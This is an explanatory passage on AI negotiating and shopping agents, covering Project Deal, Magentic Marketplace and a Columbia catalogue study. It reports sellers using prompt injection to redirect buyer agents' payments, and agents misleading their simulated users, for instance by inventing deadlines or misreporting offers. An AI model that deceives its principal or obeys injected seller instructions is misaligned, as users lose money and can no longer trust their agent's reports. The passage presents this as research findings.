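The exposure also concerned the whole market, which is easier to judge from payment records than a single purchase is. Researchers could show that millions of payments went round in circles without knowing what any of them was for, but they couldn't have told the analyst whether a credit summary described the wrong mill. Even if her 60 cents had gone to a genuine, independent seller with thousands of real customers, the blockchain would look the same whether the summary was right or wrong.

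## Project Deal: agents that traded employees' belongings

Most x402 sellers set a price, which a buyer's agent accepts or declines. When two agents haggle, the price also depends on how well each one bargains, so a buyer checking her purchase has to ask whether another agent would have paid less. *Project Deal* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment that can help answer this, because different agents traded the same goods for the same people.

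### A flea market on Slack

Sixty-nine employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered. Each had $100 to spend, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model follows throughout a task. One participant wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not a haggler. Another told his agent to start with very low offers, and a third wanted his to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

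The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat program. Software gave them turns at random, so they had little chance to win a sale by replying first, which agents can do in some other test markets. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary English. No human approved the deals, and the owners couldn't step in during a negotiation. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think people should use agents this way in the real world.

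Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees could watch one market of each kind, but they didn't know how the markets differed or which one's deals would be carried out. After the employees completed a survey, Anthropic told them that the real market was one of the two that used only Opus, and they met to exchange the goods.

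In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. One agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. Another, whose owner had let it buy something for itself, chose 19 ping-pong balls. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for a service like this, but volunteers at an AI company are a poor guide to what the general public would say.

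### What the stronger model was worth

In the two mixed markets, chance decided who got which model, so Anthropic could compare them fairly.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
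| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models performed equally well. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The price estimates use all 782 deals from the four markets and compare prices for the same item, so they aren't inflated if Opus happened to sell more valuable things. The median price was $12, so either advantage was worth about a fifth of a typical sale.

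Some gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle, for the same owner and to the same buyer, for $38. That $27 gap is ten times the average, so the bicycle is not a typical example.

A lab-grown ruby shows how such a gap can arise. When Opus was selling it, the opening price was $60, and interest from several agents raised it to $65. When Haiku was selling it, the opening price was $40, and a buyer bargained it down to $35. In a separate bargaining test, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were good at working out what the other side wanted but often failed to use that knowledge, and that the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Haiku may have lost much of the money by opening at $40. The ruby's owner could have read the whole negotiation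 and seen only ordinary haggling.

Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates may overstate how much better Opus agents bargained. The models were assigned at random, but the deals were not, so Opus agents may have found better opportunities. This matters less to the owner, since finding a more eager buyer is also part of the agent's job.

### Did the losers notice?

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. This is the experiment's most widely repeated finding, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the disadvantage itself.

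Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, almost exactly in the middle. But if the ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, these averages could hide some resentment, because ratings from buyers and sellers who felt cheated would offset each other.

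The survey also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank these from best to worst. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. If the 28 had chosen by tossing a coin, 17 or more would have picked Opus about 17% of the time, so the ranking isn't good evidence that people could tell the difference.

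The result isn't good evidence that people couldn't notice the difference, either, because the sample is too small to distinguish weak noticing from none. With only 28 people, the result is compatible with a true preference for Opus of anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If 61% of all such people really did prefer their Opus result, as in this group, an experiment of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in six. Anthropic would have needed about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The satisfaction ratings in the table have the same problem, since they lean slightly towards Opus but could easily do so by chance.

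The ranking also measures preference, not whether people noticed a loss. Someone might see that Haiku had sold his bicycle too cheaply and still prefer that market because he got a snowboard there. Someone else might prefer her Opus result because it included more deals, without suspecting anything about the prices. A direct test would have asked each person which agent had bargained better, and by how much.

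Anthropic itself says that it didn't design the experiment to study this closely and that the question needs more research.

### The comparison that owners never see

Even a survey of thousands of people would be a poor way to find this kind of loss. Suppose the owner of a broken bicycle would accept anything over $30 and the buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The owner may well be pleased with $38, which is $8 above her minimum, but she would also be pleased with $65. Her satisfaction shows that the price was acceptable, but it is little evidence of where in that $70 range the price fell.

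She could not know that she had lost $27 without seeing the sale that a better agent would have made. Her sale has no public price to compare it with, and even a full transcript would show only the offers that the two agents made. The man with two snowboards, by contrast, could see the mistake as soon as he collected the second one.

To see her loss, a buyer would need the comparison Anthropic ran, which kept the goods and instructions the same and randomly assigned people different agents. She can't do this by herself. Even with 782 deals, the estimate that Opus saved a buyer $2.45 has a margin of error of about $2 either way. A person who buys twenty things a year through an agent couldn't detect a difference that small from her own receipts.

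A consumer organisation or a regulator could compare agents by sending test buyers to the same sellers through different agents, with identical budgets and requests, and publishing the average price each agent obtained. For a single expensive purchase, a person could also have a second agent ask the same seller for a quote before the first one commits. This takes little effort, but the seller's agent might recognise the repeated request, and two agents built on the same model might make the same mistakes.

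In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled follow-up to Project Deal, employees at six offices each brought in a book for their agent to trade. Participants also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could score the agents against people's own preferences instead of asking how happy they were. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent put a pair of books in the same order as the owner 61% of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get 50%. The company thinks the agents traded well, and attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what they didn't know about their owners.

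### Does it help to tell the agent to be tough?

Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit in Project Deal from telling an agent to bargain hard, which an owner might try to make up for a weaker agent. Sellers who had asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic allowed for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers with aggressive agents paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

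Again, the experiment is too small to rule out an effect. The margin of error on the buyers' figure runs from a saving of about $3 to an extra cost of about $4.50. Opus saved its buyers $2.45, so tough instructions could have helped buyers as much as the better model did. Claude also decided which interviews counted as aggressive, and any mistakes would have made a difference harder to detect.

Other studies suggest that instructions can matter. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who had people write prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) summarises that work and reports that the results varied more than when people negotiated directly. The agents seem to have carried over differences between the people who instructed them.

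Instructions may have more effect when they give an agent something to calculate with, such as how much it loses by waiting, than when they only tell it to "be tough". In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents over simulated supply contracts, in which delay reduced the value of a deal. Each agent's prompt stated how patient it was, and both sides knew the figures. These settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the gains.

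In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the Financial Times, adds that agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better than others. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that ranked lower on their owners' lists so that every agent could get a book. Owners might approve of this generosity toward colleagues, but not toward a car dealer.

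### Overspending in simulated sales

Project Deal was a friendly market. The owners were colleagues who expected to meet when they handed over the goods, Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive, and there were no professional sellers trying to exploit the buyers. By contrast, in an academic competition that 凤凰网's report also describes, one agent tried to trick another into revealing private information with a prompt injection, a message written to make a model follow the sender's orders instead of its principal's. Project Deal also used only Claude models, so it can't show what happens when agents from different companies meet.

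The trade publication Practical Ecommerce suggests that online sellers with better agents might not earn significantly more, because prices in ordinary online shopping are fixed. If so, the bargaining gap would matter mainly for second-hand goods, cars, homes, business supplies and services priced for each job, unless agents make haggling common elsewhere.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had already tested nine models from several developers in simulated bargaining over 50 real products (cars, homes and electronics). Each model played both buyer and seller, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. The buyer agent knew the retail price and its principal's budget, and the seller agent also knew the wholesale cost. Buyers had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no sensible deal was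 possible, so both agents should have walked away.

To measure how much money a weak agent loses, the team started with one strong model, DeepSeek-R1, on both sides and then replaced it on one side with a weaker model. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more, while weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. In Project Deal, the better model was worth about the same to buyers and sellers. Homes dominate the simulation's averages, which exceed $1.2 million per sale, so the percentages may not apply to cheaper items such as laptops.

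Some of the buying agents also exceeded their budgets. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted a price above its limit in about 12% of cases, while six of the nine models did so in less than 3%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so the risk fell entirely on the people with the least to spend. Selling agents sometimes sold below cost, in up to 8% of cases.

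A payment system can prevent this kind of overspending by refusing any charge above the limit, as Stripe's $25 token did in the MPP demonstration. But a limit doesn't help when an agent pays too much within it. Some sellers in the simulation asked buyers for their budgets, and many buyer agents revealed them despite instructions not to unless necessary. The sellers then quoted prices near those budgets, and some buyers paid more than the ordinary retail price. In Project Deal, the cowboy's agent announced in its first post that it had up to $100 for a bicycle, then paid $65 for one that needed repairs.

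A generous budget can lead an agent to pay more, even if it keeps the budget secret. Buyers with more to spend tended to accept the first price within their budget, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Instead of giving the agent a high limit to be safe, a principal might do better to give it a target price and let the payment system enforce the limit.

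### Newer models

The models in both experiments are now old. Several studies from 2026 have tested newer ones, but they examine prices and mistakes in simulated negotiations rather than what human owners notice.

Models still differ in how well they negotiate. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models negotiate with the same simulated suppliers and scored each by how much of the bargaining range it kept. Accepting the first quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.811, and Kimi K2.6, from a Chinese developer, scored lowest, at 0.596. No model got the suppliers down to their lowest acceptable price.

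But it's hard to predict from agents' capability which one will get the better deal. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, whereas *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between size and results. Liang and Xu offer a possible explanation, which is that capability is a better guide within one company's range of models than between companies. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer lowered the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's best model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to top models from other companies, while Google's kept 48%. Liang and Xu also found that more capable agents create more value overall, so a strong agent can improve a deal and still get the smaller share of the gains.

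*Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that differences between agents could leave the weaker party worse off in negotiations, and that corporate agents could use manipulative sales tactics on a scale no human sales team could match. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two ways to protect people with weaker agents. Everyone could have access to a decent basic agent, or agents could carry credentials and deal only with others of similar ability. If Liang and Xu are right, matching agents by ability may not be enough, because two agents with the same capability score could still be badly mismatched.

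Newer agents still make bad deals. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the mid-range models did so in 0.6% and the best models never did. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), one buyer agent went over budget in 32.4% of negotiations with a seller running on GPT-5.4. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), one seller agent sold below cost in 38.3% of cases, although several others rarely or never did. The tests differ too much to compare these rates with one another or with the earlier ones. The last two studies each trained an agent to bargain, and neither agent broke its limit in the tests. Developers can therefore probably fix this fault, but a buyer can't assume her agent has had this training.

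### Would it help to keep the owner involved?

Project Deal did not let owners intervene once trading began. One safeguard would be to let them approve each deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, using 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models. In some negotiations, the agent worked alone from written instructions. In others, it could privately consult its user, played by another AI model, and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

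Agents with a simulated user got payouts 13.7% higher on average than agents without one. This benefit disappeared when the user replied only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", so it came from what the user told the agent. A proper conversation at the start, followed by stock replies, raised payouts by about 7%. If real people behave like the simulated ones, an owner who briefs her agent well at the start gets about half of the benefit, while one who only clicks "approve" gains little.

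However, in 14.3% of games with a user, the agent misled or pressured the user. Some agents claimed to have sent offers they hadn't, or invented deadlines. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another AI model identified these cases, so the exact rate is uncertain. Pan and colleagues found no link between this behaviour and the payout, so a good payout wouldn't show that an agent was honest.

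The simulated users couldn't see the messages between the agents and had to decide from what their own agent told them. Showing a user the exact words of the other side's offer beside her agent's summary would expose the false $52. It wouldn't help the owner of the ruby, because even if Haiku reported the $35 offer accurately, she still wouldn't know that another agent could get $65.

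## Magentic Marketplace: how speed of reply decides sales

In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market where AI agents did all the buying and selling, the seller whose offer arrived first usually made the sale (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Project Deal's software prevented this by giving agents their turns at random. Two of the Magentic Marketplace researchers, Rothschild and Mobius, had argued a few months earlier that a customer's agent could send one request to dozens of caterers with almost no effort. The customer gains little from this if her agent accepts the first answer.

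### How the market works

Each customer has a buyer agent and each business has a seller agent. The agents send all their messages through a central server with three endpoints, which are addresses where a program can send requests. An agent registers at the first, gets a list of available actions from the second, and carries out those actions through the third. Because agents look up the actions while running, researchers can add refunds or reviews without rewriting the agents.

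Agents in Magentic Marketplace can take five actions. A buyer agent can search for businesses, which returns their names and descriptions. Either side can send a text message. A seller agent can send an order proposal listing items, quantities and prices, and a buyer agent accepts it by sending a payment. The fifth action is fetching new messages. A buyer agent sees an offer only when it does this, and it can pay for the first offer before the others arrive.

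Magentic Marketplace uses invented customers and businesses in two markets, one for Mexican restaurants and one for home-improvement contractors, each with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three dishes or services and has one or two other requirements, such as outdoor seating. For each customer, the team generated several businesses that sell the right items, but only some of those businesses meet the other requirements. Because the data is invented, the researchers know the best deal available to every customer, which nobody knows in a real market.

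### Scoring a purchase

The team scores each purchase by its utility, meaning what it was worth to the customer minus what she paid:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is the value of getting everything she asked for, which the team sets at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets all her requirements and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price.

Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and the average price of the dish is $11. *V* is then $22. A restaurant that has both and charges $10 gives her a utility of $12. One that charges $8 but has no live music gives her −$8, which is worse than buying nothing. This all-or-nothing rule makes mistakes easy to count, though few diners would consider a good meal worthless because it lacked live music.

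Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases. It leaves out the sellers' profits.

### More options, worse purchases

The buyer agents shopped with two kinds of search. With perfect search, each agent started with the three businesses that best matched the request. With realistic search, it had to write its own query and got back lists of ten businesses, matched only on their menus. In both cases it had to ask the businesses for any other information it needed.

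Even with realistic search, the proprietary models did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the other requirements. With perfect search, some came close to the best possible result. Bansal and colleagues name GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among these, while Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web article about the same experiments, names GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open-weight models varied more. GPT-OSS-20B beat the proprietary GPT-4o in the restaurant market, but the open models generally did much worse when the search was realistic. Qwen3-14B, also an open model, often stopped without paying or bought from several businesses it had no apparent reason to choose.

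The team then raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. More choice should help a shopper who can read quickly, but welfare fell for every model in the test. These are approximate values from Microsoft's article, on a scale where the best possible total is about 2,200:

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
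| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

The article's text gives GPT-5's final score as 1,400, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44% fall in the paper. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the results may understate what it could do.

Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent over 110 messages per customer when it had 100 results, and still did worse than with three. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so a poor offer is more likely to arrive early. An agent that tends to accept early offers will then buy from an unsuitable business. With perfect search, the same habit does much less harm because all three businesses are good matches.

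### Businesses that cheated

In another experiment, some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up customer counts or warnings that rivals' food was unsafe. Others used prompt injection, giving the buyer agent fake instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the most aggressive fake instructions. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, fake instructions often redirected every payment to the cheating seller, and the two open models were also swayed by invented awards and popularity. The evidence on GPT-4.1 is unclear, since the paper counts it among the resistant models but a caption in Microsoft's article describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

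Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive, yet it nearly always bought from whichever business replied first.

### The first offer usually wins

Bansal and colleagues call this first-proposal bias, and they tested it separately from the effect of a business's place in the search results. In the search test, they listed three identical businesses and changed only their order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often.

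For the other test, the team recorded the order in which offers reached the buyer agent and which one it accepted. Microsoft gives these shares:

| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Qwen3-14B accepted no offers. The bias toward first offers was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

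The paper sums this up as a 10 to 30 times advantage for the business that responds first, meaning that the first offer wins 10 to 30 times as many sales as the third. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio is 14 (93.3% to 6.7%). The range doesn't cover every case. GPT-4.1's ratio with contractors is only 4.5, and GPT-4o's has no finite value because the third offer never won.

These ratios are also less precise than they look. Every share in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which is what 15 purchases per model would produce. If that is the sample size, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer 14 times and the third once. Had one of those 14 purchases gone to the third offer instead, the ratio would have fallen from 14 to 6.5. The evidence for the bias itself is stronger. Even the least biased model took the first offer in 9 of 15 purchases, and an agent picking at random among three offers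 would take the first that often or more only about 3% of the time.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the agents gave up anything by accepting the first offer. Bansal and colleagues say that the businesses were identical in the search test, but don't say whether they were in the reply test. If those offers were identical too, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first one. The test would then show that agents stop looking early, but not that they would turn down a better deal. In a talk on *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal said, "Speed beats quality." This is a reasonable worry, but to establish it, researchers would have to make the later offers better and see whether agents still ignored them.

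### A fast shop and a cheap shop

Suppose the woman with the damp basement shops in a market where that worry is justified. Her agent asks two shops for a dehumidifier under $200. The first replies in one second and offers a suitable model for $195. The second takes four seconds because its agent checks the stock, then offers the same model with the same warranty for $175.

If the faster shop makes *k* sales for every one the other makes, its share of sales is *k*/(*k* + 1). A tenfold advantage gives it 10/11, or about 91%. A thirtyfold advantage gives it 30/31, or about 97%. Among a thousand shoppers with the same request, about 909 would pay $20 too much in the first case, losing roughly $18,000 in total. In the second case, about 968 would overpay by the same amount, losing roughly $19,000.

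The second shop can't win these customers back by cutting its price to $165, because their agents have already paid by the time its offer arrives. It would do better to skip the stock check or spend that money on a faster server. If both shops then reply in a second, neither has an advantage, but both have paid for the extra speed, and shoppers may get less careful offers.

Customers in this market can lose money even if everyone is honest. As in Bansal and colleagues' simulation, they lose it because their agents make mistakes, not because the agents serve someone else's interests.

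### Why one transcript doesn't reveal it

Suppose she reads the full log of her purchase. Her agent asked for a dehumidifier under $200 and received an offer for a $195 model that suits basements. The agent checked the offer against her request and paid. Every step is reasonable, and she may be pleased that the purchase took only two seconds.

The $175 offer may not be in the log. In a market like Microsoft's, it could sit unread on the server because her agent had no reason to fetch more messages after paying. If the marketplace kept its own records, it could show her the offer. Kasbah's users noticed such mistakes only because they could see the better offer.

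Even if she found the cheaper offer, she couldn't tell whether her agent regularly missed such offers or had missed this one by chance. A year of her own purchases wouldn't settle it, because a shop that wins nearly every time may be replying faster or may just be better. To separate the two, somebody has to make the same purchase many times and change only the order of the replies.

### An audit by repeated runs

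A tester could set this up with two simulated shops. She gives the agent the same request and budget in every run and starts a new session each time so it can't remember earlier runs. In half the runs shop A's offer arrives first, and in the other half shop B's does. She then counts how often the first offer wins.

With identical offers, an unbiased agent should take the first about half the time. Ten runs can reveal an extreme bias, since an unbiased agent would take the first offer all ten times in only about one in a thousand ten-run tests. A tester needs about 200 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a milder bias, where the agent takes the first offer 60% of the time.

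She should then make the later offer cheaper, by $5, $10 and $20, to find out what the agent gives up. A standard statistical model of choice, the logit, can turn these results into a price for being first. If the first offer costs *d* dollars more than the second, the odds that the agent takes it are

e^(*c* − *bd*)

Here *c* is the advantage of coming first and *b* is how strongly the agent reacts to each extra dollar. With identical offers *d* is zero, so a tenfold advantage means that e^*c* is 10 and *c* is about 2.3. If *b* were 0.1, the first offer could cost $23 more and still win half the time. In the dehumidifier example, the fast shop's share would drop from 91% to about 58%, because the $20 saving would win back many buyers. Without an estimate of *b*, it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

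*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) applies a similar idea to marketing cues and expresses each cue's effect as the price premium it can offset. According to the study, this premium also depends on how sensitive the agent is to price. For an agent that hardly reacts to price, the premium for being first would be large even if the agent's bias were small.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) ran an audit of this kind on 28 models, but varied the order of the options rather than the time of a reply. Each model made 3,600 choices between hotels, then made them all again with the options swapped. Five models chose the first hotel listed in 88% to 100% of cases. A person who read one of those bookings would have seen a valid answer and a real hotel, with no sign of the bias. The repeated choices also revealed differences between models that were unrelated to order. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4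 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393.

A consumer organisation could run the reply test in a simulation such as Magentic Marketplace, whose code is public. It couldn't run the test on live shops because it doesn't control when they answer. According to Microsoft's instructions, users can change the simulation's search method, the number of results and the maximum number of steps an agent can take. But the company behind a commercial shopping agent would have to let testers connect the agent to the simulation, and the testers would need to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model.

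### Do newer models still do this?

The reply test used models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models, so the exact percentages describe the older models.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a 2026 successor from the same laboratory, tests newer models as buyers but gives each only one seller, so speed of reply can't matter. It scores the deal separately from the way the agent reached it, because an agent that accepts the first offer without thinking may still get a good price by luck. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually negotiated with reasonable care but got almost none of the possible savings. GPT-4.1 was both careless and unsuccessful in 95% of its purchases. Telling the agents to push for the best outcome helped GPT-5.4 most, but raised its score by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

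The newer models tended to make counter-offers in this test, but the seller's opening price was always above the buyer's limit, so an agent that respected the limit had to refuse it. The counter-offers are therefore little evidence of whether these models would still take an acceptable first offer when a better one is a few seconds away.

Evidence on whether agents favour options listed first is mixed. In Kireyev's audit, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the hotels themselves rather than their position, and the five models that kept choosing the first hotel listed were all small and older. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports a strong bias towards early options and says that any test based on agents' choices must control for it.

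### Collecting offers before choosing

A marketplace could remove most of the reward for speed by batching offers. It would send the request to every seller at once, collect replies for a fixed time, say ten seconds, and then show them all to the buyer agent together. The dehumidifier shop that needs four seconds to check its stock would no longer be at a disadvantage. Public bodies have long used sealed tenders in much the same way.

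Some research markets already batch offers this way. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), four merchants bid at the same time without seeing one another's offers, and the customer takes the offer with the highest utility. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) models a platform that contacts all its chosen sellers before any final answer arrives and completes at most one purchase. Both show that batching is practical, but neither measures how much first-proposal bias it removes. Bansal and colleagues don't report testing batching in their market either.

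Holding the offers back would solve the problem if agents take the first one only because they buy before the others arrive. The search test gives some reason for optimism, because GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little preference for any position when they saw all the businesses at once. But Qwen3-4B picked the third business listed 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. With an agent like that, the marketplace could shuffle the offers so that no seller gains from its position. This would be fairer to the sellers, but the buyer would still get an offer chosen more or less by chance.

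The offers should also stay sealed until the time is up. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market served as an anchor for later agents, even those on the opposing side. A high opening offer could therefore push up later ones if other sellers could see it. Order also mattered in one-to-one haggling in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, where the average price in a simulated camera sale was lower when the buyer named a price first.

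Batching has drawbacks. A ten-second wait hardly matters when buying a dehumidifier, but would be a nuisance for an agent making forty small data purchases in a row. A deadline would still exclude slow sellers, such as a caterer who has to ask the kitchen. The marketplace would also see every offer before the buyer does, so it would need rules against tipping off a favoured seller. And a batch of a hundred offers could confuse an agent, just as a hundred search results did.

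For simple requests, an ordinary program, rather than the language model, could make the final choice. It could discard every offer that fails a requirement and pick the cheapest of the rest, as the formula for utility implies. The model would still be useful for understanding the request and questioning the sellers. A program couldn't choose a wedding caterer this way, because the customer may not know what matters to her until she compares the menus.

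An auction also gives no advantage to fast replies, though it can waste value in other ways. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies a market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's request. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform and earns a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. Bidders gain by offering less than the job is worth to them, so the agent that would answer best may lose. In the worst case, the market loses 1/e, or about 37%, of the value it could have created, but losses in realistic simulations were often much smaller.

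Batching would also make the log more useful to the woman who bought the dehumidifier. The log would show that her agent had received both offers, one at $175 and one at $195, before it paid, and she could ask why it had chosen the more expensive one.

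## Product listings written for machine buyers: the Columbia shopping experiment

In Magentic Marketplace, the seller whose offer arrived first usually made the sale. In an ordinary catalogue, every listing is already there when the agent arrives, so the agent's choice depends on other things, such as wording, price, ratings, position on the page and the platform's labels. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), a study from Columbia Business School, Yale and the company MyCustomAI, measured how much each of these matters.

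### A shop with eight products

The Columbia experiment uses a mock online shop with one page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste and staplers to washing machines. Each page shows eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. The agent searches for a product, takes a screenshot and picks one item. It doesn't scroll, read reviews or move between pages, so the test covers only the choice itself.

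On a real site, a lamp at the top of the page may sell well because of its position, or it may have been put there because it was already selling well. To separate cause from effect, the team made 500 versions of each category's page. They shuffled the products, assigned the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" at random, and slightly raised or lowered each product's price, rating and number of reviews. Because the labels were random, if a product sells better with one, the label must be the cause.

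Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the shopping, and each made nearly 4,000 usable choices. The team left out reasoning models because they were slow, though these models work through a problem before answering and might choose more carefully.

### What changed the agents' choices

To separate the effects, the researchers used a conditional logit, a fuller version of the model of choice that can put a price on replying first. Each product gets a score *s*, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a term for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product *j* is then

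e^(*s*ⱼ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*₈))

If all eight products were identical, an agent that ignored position would pick each of them 12.5% of the time. The team's estimates imply these shares instead:

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom row | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
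| GPT-4.1, top row | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom row | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom row | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favoured products in the top row, but the best position within that row differed by model. A product in the top left corner got more than a third of all sales with GPT-4.1, but less than an average share with Claude Sonnet 4. A platform therefore can't design one page layout that is fair to sellers for every agent.

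The next table takes a product that the agent picks 10% of the time and shows how each change, made alone, would affect that rate. Allouah and colleagues give the figures for the "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" labels and for the rating. The other figures follow from their estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
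| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Only X Remaining" label | No clear effect | No clear effect | 7.3% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

The agents sensibly favored cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, and were less likely to choose advertised ones. But an extra tenth of a star raised a product's chances of being chosen more than a 10% price cut did. A platform's endorsement raised them more than either, except with GPT-4.1, for which the endorsement and the extra tenth of a star had about the same effect.

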